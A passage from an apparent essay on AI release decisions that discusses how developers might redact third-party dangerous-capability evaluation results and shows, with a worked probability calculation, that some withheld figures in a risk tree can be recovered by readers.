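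Redaction is harder to deal with. A company might publish the verdict and remove the supporting evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's report. It could instead remove only the sensitive tasks and results and keep the probabilities.

Some numbers matter more than others. Suppose the developer publishes the 56 per cent weight on sound tests, with its 2 per cent chance of danger, but withholds both the total and the chance of danger if the tests were misleading. Readers can then work out only that the total is between 1 and 45 per cent, which is no help when the break-even point is 5.6. On the other hand, if the developer publishes the total and every other number in the tree, removing only the chance that elicitation fell short achieves nothing. A reader can recover it:

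(9.92 − 4.4) / (32 − 4.4) = 0.20

If the company has to withhold more than this, an outside reviewer with access to the full tree could publish her own probability for the verdict and list the branches she could check. The board should see the unredacted version in any case, because it approves the release and the redactions are meant to keep secrets from competitors.
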